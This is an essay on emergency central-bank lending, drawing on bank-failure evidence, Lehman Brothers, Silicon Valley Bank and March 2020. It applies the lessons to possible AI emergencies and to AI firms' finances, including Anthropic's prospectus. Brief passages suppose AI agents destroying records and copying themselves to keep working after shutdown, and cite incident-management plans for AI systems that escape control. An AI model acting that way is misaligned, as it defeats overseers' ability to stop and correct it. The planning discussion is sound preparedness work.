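Goodfriend and King (1988), in *Financial Deregulation, Monetary Policy, and Central Banking*, asked whether a central bank needs to make this judgement at all. It can buy government bonds on the open market with new money, which ends up in the banking system. Banks that have the money can then lend it to banks that need it, so the central bank can supply cash to the whole system without examining any particular borrower.

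If everybody could see what a bank's loans were worth, somebody would always lend it that much, so every solvent bank would also be liquid. A bank can be solvent and short of cash only because outsiders can't easily find out what its loans are worth. Lenders who can't tell strong banks from weak ones charge them all the same rate, which may be high enough to make a strong bank fail.

The solvent bank in the example needs 80 and can afford interest of up to 12.5 percent. Suppose lenders want a return of 5 percent and think that one borrower in ten will repay nothing. They then have to charge about 16.7 percent. At that rate the bank will owe more than 93, but its loans will bring in only 90.

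Private lenders that offer credit lines monitor a borrower for years, in return for fees, so they already know its condition when it asks for money. Goodfriend and King see the central bank's emergency lending as a similar credit line, which is why it comes with bank supervision. They know of no evidence that a central bank monitors borrowers better than private lenders. It may do so worse, since politicians press it to support large banks. If it lends to any bank at one rate without supervision, sound banks will use their private credit lines and only insolvent banks will borrow from it.

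They also see a weakness in relying on good collateral. A loan against Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, is worth little to a bank that could sell the bills instead. This is a fair objection to a very strict collateral test, but Bagehot's test was looser because it judged a security by its standing in ordinary times.

Some evidence suggests that banks can judge one another. *Bank Failures*, a 2026 research review, describes a study which found that the American market for overnight loans between banks stayed open in 2008, although riskier borrowers had to pay much more. In the German crisis of 1931, most banks lost deposits, but other banks withdrew their deposits almost only from those that later failed.

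The Bank of New York is a difficult case for this view because the market knew the bank was sound but still could not lend to it fast enough. Goodfriend and King exclude credit connected with the payments system from their argument, which partly resolves the difficulty. Diamond makes a broader objection in *Banking Policy and Monetary Policy* (2022). When a central bank buys government bonds, the new money goes to the sellers, who in a panic may refuse to lend to banks at any rate a bank could survive. He would have the central bank lend to banks directly, with the banks' loans as collateral.

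Diamond also questions how much the line between solvent and insolvent should matter. If a bank's failure would do great damage to others, he argues, the case for saving a bank that is just insolvent is almost the same as the case for saving one that is just solvent. Suppose a failure would cost outsiders 20. The difference between a bank with a net worth of +1 and one with −1 is only 2, which is small compared with 20. The argument does not apply to a bank with a net worth of −30, and it depends on the authorities knowing that the bank is near the line, which is hard. But it makes an error of one or two points less alarming. Goodfriend and King would answer that banks take more risk when they expect such rescues.

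### What the records of failed banks show

These arguments leave open how often solvent banks fail for lack of cash. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) assembled balance sheets for about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. The early years are especially useful because the United States had no federal deposit insurance until the 1930s, so runs were common.

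Most of the banks that failed had been getting weaker for years as their bad loans rose, their capital shrank, and they relied more on expensive borrowing instead of ordinary deposits. A bank in the worst 5 percent on both insolvency risk and expensive funding had a more than one in four chance of failing within three years. The three economists also tested how well published accounts predict failure within a year. Given one bank that was about to fail and one that wasn't, their model assigned the failing bank the higher risk 86 percent of the time before deposit insurance, and more than 90 percent of the time in the modern period. Failures that involved runs were about as predictable as the rest.

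However, in the Rochet and Vives model, a panic brings down weak banks that are still solvent, which would produce the same pattern. So the economists looked at how much creditors eventually got back, using the records of national (federally chartered) banks that failed between 1865 and 1934. An official receiver collected what each bank was owed, usually over several years, and needed a court order to sell its assets.

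*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reports that the receivers recovered enough on average to cover 75 percent of the debts. The insolvent bank in the example, at 90 percent, would have been better than most.

| Share of debts recovered | All failures | Failures after a run |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 16% | 20% |
| 50 to 70% | 20% | 23% |
| 70 to 85% | 22% | 26% |
| 85 to 100% | 21% | 19% |
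| 100% or more | 19% | 12% |

The table counts a run as a loss of more than 7.5 percent of deposits just before the bank closed. These figures may understate how many of the failed banks were solvent, because closing a bank can reduce the value of its loans. If closing destroys no value, 8 percent of all the failures were runs on solvent banks. If it destroys a fifth of the bank's value, a bank that repaid only 80 percent of what it owed might have been solvent while it was open, and the share rises to 22 percent. Correia and colleagues regard both assumptions as extreme.

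Later events may also have lowered the recoveries. A bank that closed in 1930 might have been solvent at that year's prices, but its receiver was collecting loans through the worst years of the Depression. Correia and colleagues do find that the Depression was different, in that more banks failed at its height than the banks' earlier accounts would have predicted.

A sample of failed banks also leaves out every solvent bank that had a run and survived. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers for such banks. They found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934, and more of these banks survived than failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of those that had a run failed. Banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run. The economists also identified 53 runs that began with a false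 rumour or a misunderstanding, and only 11 percent of those ended in failure.

Some of the strong banks survived by borrowing from other banks, and others by getting more money from their owners. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank stopped paying depositors for a time, which often let examiners go through its books. A sound bank could then reopen. The examiners seem to have judged assets well. They sorted a closed bank's assets into good, doubtful and worthless, and these groups later brought in 89, 54 and 8 cents on the dollar.

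This evidence weakens the idea that panics regularly destroy healthy banks. It is compatible with the evidence from Mississippi, where the Atlanta Fed's lending made a large difference during one panic winter in the Depression. Runs on solvent banks can still account for a small share of failures over seventy years. The Atlanta Fed was also doing quickly what other banks and temporary closures had done in earlier panics.

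Goodhart's claim needs qualifying, because although an official may not be able to determine overnight whether a bank is solvent, years of published accounts will give a fair idea of whether it is likely to be weak. Officials should presume that a bank that grew fast, lost money and turned to expensive funding is insolvent unless there is strong evidence otherwise. The accounts help much less with a bank that looks neither weak nor strong, and not at all with a new kind of business that has no history of failures to learn from.

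### Lehman Brothers

The best-known argument over this judgement concerns Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Lehman had no ordinary depositors and financed much of its business with very short loans secured on securities it owned. In its last week, the lenders stopped renewing those loans. Its last accounts showed assets of about $600 billion and a net worth of $28 billion, so a fall of less than 5 percent in the assets' value would have made it insolvent. Many of those assets were property investments that hardly anybody was buying.

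The officials in charge were Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, and Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed. They have said they could not legally save Lehman because it lacked the collateral for a loan of the size it needed. They have also said a loan would not have worked, because creditors would have taken the cash and left, and the Federal Reserve would have been left holding the assets of a firm that failed anyway. The same thing happens to the insolvent bank in the example, except that the officials also feared the lender would lose money.

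Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). Most of the lenders who were leaving held Lehman's securities as collateral, and when Lehman repaid them it would get the securities back and could pledge them to the Federal Reserve. Lehman also had a good deal of long-term debt that nobody could call in early, and most of the assets it had bought with that money were free to pledge. Ball calculates that Lehman had more than enough collateral to replace the funding it was likely to lose over the following weeks. He is more cautious about Lehman's solvency, which he considers borderline.

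Ball also found no sign that officials had made such a calculation before they let the firm fail. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure, and he did not say that the law had prevented a rescue. The Federal Reserve also lent to Lehman's brokerage subsidiary for several days after the parent filed, until Barclays took over most of its business. Ball thinks the officials feared the political reaction to another rescue and underestimated the damage.

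Ball's argument about collateral is stronger than the officials', because his calculation can be checked and they have never published one that answers it. The Federal Reserve could therefore probably have lent to Lehman for some weeks without much risk to itself. The officials' doubts about whether Lehman would have survived are reasonable, since a firm close to insolvency in September 2008, with property prices still falling, might well have been insolvent by Christmas. But a few weeks of lending would have allowed time to find a buyer or close the firm in an orderly way, which the bankruptcy did not.

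The amounts creditors eventually recovered don't settle whether Lehman was insolvent before it went bankrupt. Ordinary creditors of the parent company got back well under half of what they were owed, which suggests that its debts far exceeded its assets, but the sudden bankruptcy itself also caused large losses. Lehman's main European company, in London, went bankrupt the same day and eventually paid its creditors in full, with interest.

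### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and the funds that invested in them. By value, most of these deposits were above the insured limit. When deposits grew quickly in 2020 and 2021, the bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds that paid very low interest rates, and market rates then rose.

A bond that pays 1.5 a year for ten years and then returns 100 is worth about 80 once new bonds pay 4 percent. Its holder will still receive the full 100, but only after ten years of low interest. At the end of 2022 the bank had a net worth of about $16 billion, before deducting losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep. Both figures were in its published accounts.

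On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed it that morning. The bank had prepared very little collateral for borrowing from the Federal Reserve and could not move more there in time.

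The shortage of time that Goodhart describes has seldom been so severe, since nobody can audit a large bank in a day. But the losses on the bonds were visible in the bank's accounts without an audit. Depositors were slow to notice them, as Correia and colleagues find they usually are. The bank could have sold its government bonds easily, and 80 was a fair price, so its trouble had little to do with a fire sale. Goodfriend and King had allowed for such a case, in which a rise in interest rates makes banks insolvent and no amount of extra money in the market can help.

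On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. The Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to other banks for up to a year against government and government-backed bonds at their face value. A bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would sell for $80, whereas a lender taking a haircut would have lent less than $80. The Federal Reserve would have a claim on a failed borrower's other assets, and the Treasury had set aside $25 billion to cover losses.

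Whether such a bank was solvent depended on whether its depositors stayed. A bank might own one of these bonds, with a face value of 100, and owe depositors 90. If they stay and accept 0.5 percent interest, the bank pays them 0.45 a year out of the 1.5 it earns, and has 100 to repay the 90 when the bond matures. If they leave and the bank has to borrow the 90 at 4 percent, it pays 3.6 a year, 2.1 more than it earns. Over ten years the shortfall adds up to 21, more than twice the bank's margin of 10, so the bank is insolvent even if it never sells the bond.

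Lending at face value gave banks the cash to meet withdrawals but did nothing about the missing income, because the Federal Reserve charged a market rate of interest. The loans gave banks a year to raise capital or win back deposits, which was probably enough for many of them. The Federal Reserve stopped making the loans in March 2024, and the banks repaid them. Before then, some banks had borrowed for profit, because for a time the programme charged less interest than the Federal Reserve paid on the cash banks kept with it. The guarantee announced the same weekend may have done more than the loans to calm depositors, but the two effects are hard to separate.

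### Recognising a mistake afterwards

When a central bank lends to an insolvent bank, the pressure usually returns after each loan. First Republic, a Californian bank, suffered a run in March 2023. It borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve, and on 16 March eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it to show their confidence. Customers kept leaving, and regulators closed it on 1 May. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank with many bad loans, is a slower example. Goodfriend and King note that it borrowed from the Federal Reserve from May 1984 until February 1985, and owed more than $4 billion for much of that time.

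A long period of borrowing doesn't prove insolvency, because the whole market may still be frozen. Insolvency is more likely if the borrower fails to recover when other banks do, or if it runs out of good collateral and starts to offer worse. A jump in bank shares after a rescue is weak evidence that the rescuers were right. Correia and colleagues cite research on many countries finding that such gains are usually modest and short-lived when the banks have suffered large losses.

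The opposite mistake, refusing to lend to a solvent bank, becomes apparent when the bank's assets later pay every creditor in full. About one in five of the national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934 repaid their creditors in full. Full repayment does not prove that a bank was solvent when it was refused, since asset prices may have recovered for reasons nobody could have foreseen, or because the authorities rescued everyone else. And if closing a solvent bank ruined its assets, creditors will lose money and the refusal will look justified.

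The evidence can also take days or years to appear. First Republic was in trouble again within days of receiving the $30 billion, while Lehman's London creditors waited more than five years to be repaid in full.

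## Sorting an AI emergency into what money can and cannot stop

In an AI emergency, much of the damage may have nothing to do with anybody's balance sheet. Before officials ask whether a borrower is solvent, they have to work out which part of the trouble a loan could reach. The conditions that let emergency lending stop a run suggest five questions, to ask in this order:

1. What is running out?
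2. Would the damage stop if people believed it would stop?
3. Can some authority create the missing thing faster than people demand it?
4. Does the threatened asset still exist, and is it worth more if left alone?
5. Can the authority undo the intervention if its judgement was wrong?

This list comes from the theory of runs. It is not an established protocol, and nobody has tested it on a real AI emergency. The questions are in this order because officials can often answer the early ones within an hour, whereas the fourth may need an audit.

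Officials should identify what is running out by asking what would end the problem if someone delivered it tonight. In a bank run, depositors need cash. A hospital may also ask for emergency money after an AI agent wipes its patient records, but it needs a backup copy so that its doctors can check who is allergic to penicillin.

An emergency's confidence component is the part of its damage that would stop if people believed it would stop. One way to estimate it is to ask how much harm would be avoided if everyone woke up certain that the danger had passed. When the insolvent bank in the earlier example had a run without help, the run caused 28 of its depositors' loss of 38, and bad loans caused the other 10. Depositors who stay calm make their bank safer, but in a disease outbreak confidence can make matters worse, because people who wrongly believe the infection has gone will go out and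 spread it.

A central bank can create its own currency almost at once, and a believable promise to do so may be enough to stop a panic, as Draghi's was. Promises work this way only when fear causes the damage. For example, promising a vaccine next year does not protect anyone from infection this week.

We can extend the test of solvency to things other than loans by asking whether the asset survives. A sound bank's loans do, since they bring in more if the bank waits. A stolen secret does not survive, because waiting does not make it secret again, even though its owner still has a copy. This is irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later payment or action can undo, even if somebody compensates the victims.

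Officials will often be unsure about the asset, so it matters a great deal whether they can reverse a decision. A lender can decline to renew a one-month loan against good collateral. A guarantee is harder to withdraw because creditors have relied on it in deciding to stay, and the government cannot take back a grant it has paid. Reversibility also matters for measures that involve no money. A company can usually restart a model it has switched off, with some disruption to its customers, but it cannot recover the only copy of a log it has deleted. Doing nothing may also be irreversible, as it was when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

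### March 2020, part by part

The COVID-19 pandemic involved three problems that needed different remedies, so the questions have to be answered separately for each. In March 2020 investors were rushing to turn bonds into cash, closed businesses and their workers were losing income, and the disease was killing people.

American companies had more than $9.6 trillion of bonds outstanding, and they usually repay old bonds by selling new ones. Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues (2022), in *The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities*, explain why this market could suffer something like a bank run. Many of the bonds belonged to mutual funds, which let investors withdraw on any day even though the bonds may be hard to sell. Investors who leave early may therefore get a better price. Investors took almost $200 billion out of corporate bond funds in the last two weeks of March.

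A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over comparable government debt. Between 20 February and 21 March, spreads rose by 2 percentage points for the safest companies and by 3.7 points for those rated BBB, the lowest investment grade. Some of this rise reflected a danger of default, but the order in which investors sold bonds suggests that much of it came from a shortage of cash. Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*, note that investors first sold safe bonds close to maturity, because these were the easiest to sell. Investors worried mainly about default would have sold risky bonds first.

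The other sign comes from the price of insurance against default. On 23 March a buyer could in principle have bought a typical investment-grade bond, insured it, and still earned about 1.75 percentage points more than on government debt, compared with the usual 0.2 points or so. Fear of default cannot explain a gap that remains after the buyer has paid for the insurance. This evidence separates illiquidity from insolvency without an audit, but it exists only where both the bonds and the insurance trade.

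On the same day, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. One facility would buy new bonds from companies and another would buy existing bonds from investors. Together they could spend up to $750 billion, and the Treasury committed $75 billion to absorb losses. The companies generally had to be investment grade on the day of the announcement, and any company selling new bonds to the Fed had to certify that it was not insolvent.

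Within a week of the announcement, spreads fell by about 1.1 percentage points for companies rated A or better and 1.5 points for those rated BBB, undoing roughly half of the earlier rise. The Fed did not buy anything until seven weeks after the announcement, and it eventually bought $14 billion, less than 2 percent of its limit. No company ever used the facility for new bonds.

The Fed also announced several other programmes that week, and Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief act. To isolate the effect of the bond programme, Gilchrist and colleagues compared bonds the Fed could buy with bonds it could not. After 23 March, spreads fell more on eligible short-term bonds than on ineligible longer-term ones, which suggests that the programme itself made a difference. The later purchases narrowed spreads on eligible bonds by only about 0.02 percentage points more than on ineligible ones. Gilchrist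 and colleagues conclude that a central bank whose promises markets trust "needs to do less (if anything)" to keep them.

That conclusion fits the safer companies best. The Fed's promise to buy bonds caused most of the market's recovery, but Boyarchenko and colleagues find that spreads improved little between 9 April and 12 May, then fell further once the Fed began buying. Some dealers also did not return to the riskier bonds until then.

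The intervention was also fairly easy to undo. The Fed bought individual bonds only if they had five years or less to run, so it could have waited for them to mature. It had disposed of the whole portfolio by the end of August 2021, and the sales did no visible harm to the market. But the Fed could not undo the precedent, and investors may now expect the same help in the next panic.

The lost income was a different problem. In *Covid-19 and the economy*, Jerome Powell (2020), then the Federal Reserve's chair, stressed that the Fed had "lending powers, not spending powers". He explained that it could make only secured loans to solvent borrowers and had to expect full repayment. Others needed "direct fiscal support rather than a loan they would struggle to repay", which only elected officials could provide.

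A month later, Powell (2020), *Current economic issues*, put job losses at more than 20 million in two months. Almost 40 percent of people who had been working in February and lived in households earning less than $40,000 a year had lost a job in March. Congress had by then provided about $2.9 trillion, or 14 percent of annual national output.

Powell also warned that "the passage of time can turn liquidity problems into solvency problems". Suppose a restaurant with no debts has to close but still owes 10,000 a month in rent and other costs. A buyer would pay 80,000 for it once it can reopen. If it borrows to cover those costs, it is still solvent after three months, when it owes 30,000, but it becomes insolvent after eight months, when its debt passes 80,000. A lender that was right to help at first may therefore be wrong to continue. A grant would cover the same costs without adding debt,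 but the government would not get the money back.

Neither lending nor spending could stop the virus from spreading between people who met. The official death count is above 7 million, and Chatham House, a policy institute in London, cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths worldwide. It credits vaccines with finally bringing the fatality rate down sharply.

| Question | The rush out of bonds | Lost wages and sales | The disease |
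|---|---|---|---|
| What was running out? | Cash | Income | Immunity, treatment and hospital care |
| Would belief have stopped the damage? | Mostly | Very little while businesses stayed shut | No, and false confidence would have spread it |
| Could an authority create the missing thing in time? | Yes, the Federal Reserve | Yes, Congress, by spending | No, a vaccine took months |
| Did the threatened asset survive? | Usually, since most of the companies could still pay | Often, if the closure was short | Not for those who died |
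| Could the authority change course? | Yes, it sold the bonds | It could stop paying but not recover what it had paid | It could lift restrictions but not reverse infections |

Officials could have misjudged the emergency by looking at only one part of it, concluding from the disease that lending was pointless or from the bond market that the worst was over by April. The parts still affected one another. The virus had started the rush for cash, and a longer closure would have made more companies insolvent. Powell told 60 Minutes that financial support could keep people and businesses out of insolvency for three to six months while the health authorities did their work. "We can buy time with that," he said. That time was useful because others were using it to develop vaccines and treatments.

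### Eight AI emergencies

The table below divides eight possible emergencies in the same way. "Money" here means a loan or a guarantee. A government can also spend directly on whatever is scarce, but that works only if someone can supply it in time.

| Emergency | Part money can stop | Part money cannot stop | Scarce thing needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab's funding collapses | A rush by lenders and suppliers to be paid first, if the business is worth more than its debts | Losses on services that cost more to provide than customers pay | Customers willing to pay the full cost |
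| A data-centre borrower defaults | A fire sale of chips and buildings | Too little demand for computing, and chips that lose value with age | Tenants with long contracts |
| AI-made rumours start a bank run | Withdrawals from a sound bank | The flow of false messages, and any real losses at the bank | Accurate information from a source people trust |
| A payment firm has an outage | Missed bills and wages among those waiting for payments | The fault itself | A repair, or another route for payments |
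| Somebody corrupts a bank's records | A rush to withdraw, and customers' immediate need for cash | Uncertainty about who owns what | A clean, recent copy of the records |
| Thieves steal model weights | Flight by the lab's lenders | The thieves' ability to run the model | Defences against what the model can do |
| Agents act on outside systems | Victims' cash shortages while their systems are down | Further intrusions, and data already copied or destroyed | The means to find and cut off every copy |
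| Somebody releases an engineered pathogen | The rush for cash that an outbreak sets off | Infection and death | Vaccines, treatments, protective equipment and medical staff |

In the cases of theft, rogue agents and disease, the financial trouble is a by-product, and lending may contain it without reducing the original harm. The table also doesn't show how large the financial trouble would be, because that depends on circumstances. If thieves take the weights of a lab with plenty of cash and few debts, there may be almost no run for a lender to stop. Several emergencies may also happen together, since an agent that corrupts a bank's records will probably set off rumours too.

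Even a single company's debts may need to be sorted separately. The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reports on CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. On 25 November 2026, the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, and one of its bonds yielded 18 percent. Yet investors had already shown enough interest to fill a new loan at 7 to 7.5 percent, because it came with a claim on chips for Meta and a contract under which Meta would pay for them. The lenders were judging the security more than the borrower, as Bagehot advised.

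### What AI crisis plans take from finance

Proposals for handling AI emergencies already borrow a lot from finance, mainly its methods for coordinating institutions and halting activity. None of the proposals below appears to divide an emergency into parts based on what money can do about each.

Chatham House studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19 for lessons about AI. It attributes the relative success of the financial response to existing institutions, authority concentrated in a few hands, a shared understanding of the problem, and harm to all the major economies at once. These features explain why governments could act quickly, but the action worked because central banks could create what the markets were short of. The account of COVID-19 concentrates on health agencies, national restrictions and vaccines, and omits the emergency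 lending, which went comparatively well.

Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements in advance and have technical teams ready to respond across borders. It also suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to financial shocks that AI helps to cause. This is sensible for a bank run or a payment outage, but finance officials can do little against a pathogen.

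*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends choosing a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis and checking which laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would take part. It cites Chatham House's point that governments built their response networks during past crises instead of before them. Choosing leaders early should save time, but a single emergency may need more than one lead institution. A plan for an engineered pathogen would presumably put health officials in charge, and it should also specify who calls the central bank when investors start selling.

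Circuit breakers are a popular idea borrowed from finance. On a stock exchange, they halt trading automatically after a steep fall in prices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends similar devices for AI systems that escape control by accident, and a series of escalating measures when an adversary is involved. It describes circuit breakers as easy to reset and the escalating measures as much harder to reverse. This is close to a distinction between actions an authority can undo and those it cannot.

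A circuit breaker pauses activity without creating money, much as a bank does when it suspends withdrawals. The pause helps only if little gets worse while it lasts. Shares still exist when the exchange reopens, but an AI agent that has copied itself elsewhere may keep working while officials investigate the machine they have switched off. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, treats the decision to trip such a breaker as a problem of controlling a system that is only partly observable. It focuses on financial firms that all come to rely on similar AI agents, so that their mistakes are no longer independent.

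Reporting rules are another model. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to report serious technology failures. Such reports could help officials identify what is running out, but they do not supply it.

In *AI and Systemic Risk*, Cecchetti and Lumsdaine warn that AI can spread misinformation and that depositors or investors may run when a system they do not understand behaves unexpectedly. They propose adjusting the facilities through which central banks lend, along with stronger circuit breakers and revised capital rules. Because their subject is the financial system, they do not need to say what should happen where lending cannot help.

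Other proposals start from the fear that governments will spend too freely. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescues if the AI market collapses. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft resolution by House Democrats, reported in October 2026 but not yet introduced. The draft calls on Congress to refuse new funds or exceptional regulatory support to firms facing "insolvency or financial collapse" because of trouble in the AI market, and instead to support the Americans who are harmed.

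The resolution separates companies from the people their failure would hurt, much as Powell separated loans from direct support. But it treats insolvency and collapse alike, even though a solvent bank can collapse if it runs out of cash. If Congress followed the resolution, the Federal Reserve could still lend to such a bank under its ordinary powers, but it would be much harder to set up a programme like the one of March 2020, which relied on Treasury money to absorb losses.

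## Judging an AI company that is short of money

A rule against rescuing insolvent AI companies would be hard to apply because the usual tests for insolvency come from banking. An AI company owes money to lenders, landlords and suppliers rather than depositors, and most of these creditors cannot demand payment before a fixed date. Something like a run can still happen, but it involves different people and usually takes longer.

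### Who can leave

Investors can hold back money they have promised, because they often pay in stages or attach conditions. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Google and the chipmaker AMD tie part of their funding for Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes Claude, to its leases or to equipment entering service. Suppliers that used to wait for payment may want it before they deliver. Bondholders usually can't ask for their money early, but they can refuse to lend again when a bond falls due. Customers and staff can move to a rival. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, and $35 billion of revenue over the previous twelve months, so losing a few hundred researchers could matter a great deal.

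An AI company's customers have less reason than bank depositors to leave within hours. Cancelling doesn't drain a pool of money that other customers rely on, as a bank withdrawal does, and the only gain is having another supplier ready if the company closes. Customers who pay in advance are closer to depositors, because they become creditors if the company fails before delivering. According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the computing company CoreWeave told investors in November 2026 that it would collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

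A slow run may do more lasting damage than a fast one. Suppose a lab has 20 in cash, debts of 60 and yearly revenue of 12, and a buyer would pay five times revenue for the business. Its assets are worth 80, so it is solvent. Then customers who provide half its revenue leave because they hear it may close. The business is now worth 30, so the lab has assets of 50 against debts of 60 and is insolvent. This happens because the lab's main asset is its business, which depends on the customers who are leaving, whereas a bank's loans don't depend on its depositors in this way.

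An emergency loan would not change the lab's net worth of −10 unless some customers came back. They might return if they left only because they feared a shutdown, but they would not if a rival had a better model. The loss caused by fear of a shutdown belongs to the confidence component. Officials could check when customers started leaving, because those who left before anyone doubted the lab's finances probably had another reason.

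### Chips, weights and contracts as collateral

Bagehot's advice to judge the security and ignore the borrower is also hard to follow here. Chips are the easiest of an AI company's main assets to pledge, but they lose value quickly. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes a financing in which a new company will buy Broadcom chips and networking gear and lease them to Anthropic. The senior lenders, who have first claim on the equipment, provide about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the $63 billion. If the equipment costs the full amount, their haircut is 31 percent. Broadcom has also promised to absorb part of any loss.

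If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, which is only an assumption, a 31 percent haircut disappears in about fifteen months unless the borrower keeps repaying. A lender against chips therefore loses security every month, while a central bank that lends against sound mortgages can wait. The type of chip matters too. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, produced by Broadcom, would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

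Model weights are harder to value. A lender that took possession of them would need chips to run them, staff to maintain them and customers who still wanted them, and a rival's next release could make them nearly worthless.

Expected revenue can be excellent collateral if a financially strong customer has signed a binding contract. That is why CoreWeave could borrow cheaply against payments from Meta. Anthropic has less of this security. Its bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

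AI chips have also traded almost entirely during a boom, so an official has no price from ordinary times to use for comparison.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first full look at its finances. On 30 June the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, together nearly as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

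The prospectus also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on instruments that investors can convert into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company 100 and may take shares instead of repayment. If the company's value triples, those shares may be worth 300. Under accounting rules, the company must then record a further debt of 200 and a loss of 200, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's loss from running its business was $693 million.

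An official who looked only at recorded net worth would therefore think Anthropic was getting weaker as investors became more optimistic about it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports the same charge for earlier years, from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025. The debt disappears when investors take their shares.

Anthropic's promises to buy computing are a more serious concern. Muppidi and Hirsch, writing for the New York Times, tallied agreements worth up to $807 billion. The one with SpaceX can be cancelled from 2027 at 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion agreement with Amazon lasts until 2036. An amended prospectus of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. Adding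 those gives the $1.05 trillion to $1.07 trillion that the investor Michael Burry counts in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is 'Betting Its Entire Existence On Optimism'*.

These totals mix very different obligations. The table of contractual obligations in the amended prospectus lists about $320 billion under contracts Anthropic cannot cancel. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that another $213.8 billion depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or comes with a right to terminate.

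### If revenue halved

Anthropic's accounts for the quarter to 30 September allow a rough calculation of how long its cash would last. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and cash and short-term investments of $131.8 billion. The calculation rests on three assumptions: revenue halves overnight and stays at $33.9 billion a year, Anthropic makes no cuts, and nobody gives it new money or more time to pay.

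The answer depends mainly on the cost of computing. At the third-quarter rate, total operating costs would be $70.1 billion a year. But Anthropic has more computing on the way, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months. Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026) cites a broker's estimate that each dollar spent on computing brought in $1.72 of revenue in the third quarter. That implies quarterly costs of about $9.9 billion for computing and $7.7 billion for everything else, or $30.7 billion a year for everything else. Burry projects higher payments of $101 billion in 2027, $112 billion in 2028 and $127 billion in 2029.

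| Assumption about costs | Yearly costs | Yearly shortfall | September's cash lasts | Cash after the listing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All costs stay at the third-quarter rate | $70.1bn | $36.2bn | 3.6 years | 6.6 years |
| $69.8bn of commitments each year, plus other costs | $100.5bn | $66.6bn | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Burry's projected payments, plus other costs | $131.7bn, then rising | $97.8bn, then rising | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |

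The last column adds the money from Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November. The company received about $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and The Tech Portal reports a further $26 billion from a private sale of shares to six companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet. The column's total is therefore $237.2 billion, before fees and any change in the cash balance since September.

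The middle row seems the most useful for an official. A company short of money would presumably cancel the SpaceX contract, which Burry includes, but could not escape most of the others. Two years is only an estimate. The money might last longer because operating costs include items that use no cash, such as pay in shares. Cape Fear Advisors count only $45.8 billion for longer-term computing in the year to September 2027, which would extend the two years to about three. But the yearly bill rises later in the decade.

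Anthropic could not save much by closing its research department. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic would owe that money even if it stopped using the chips, because it cannot cancel the contracts.

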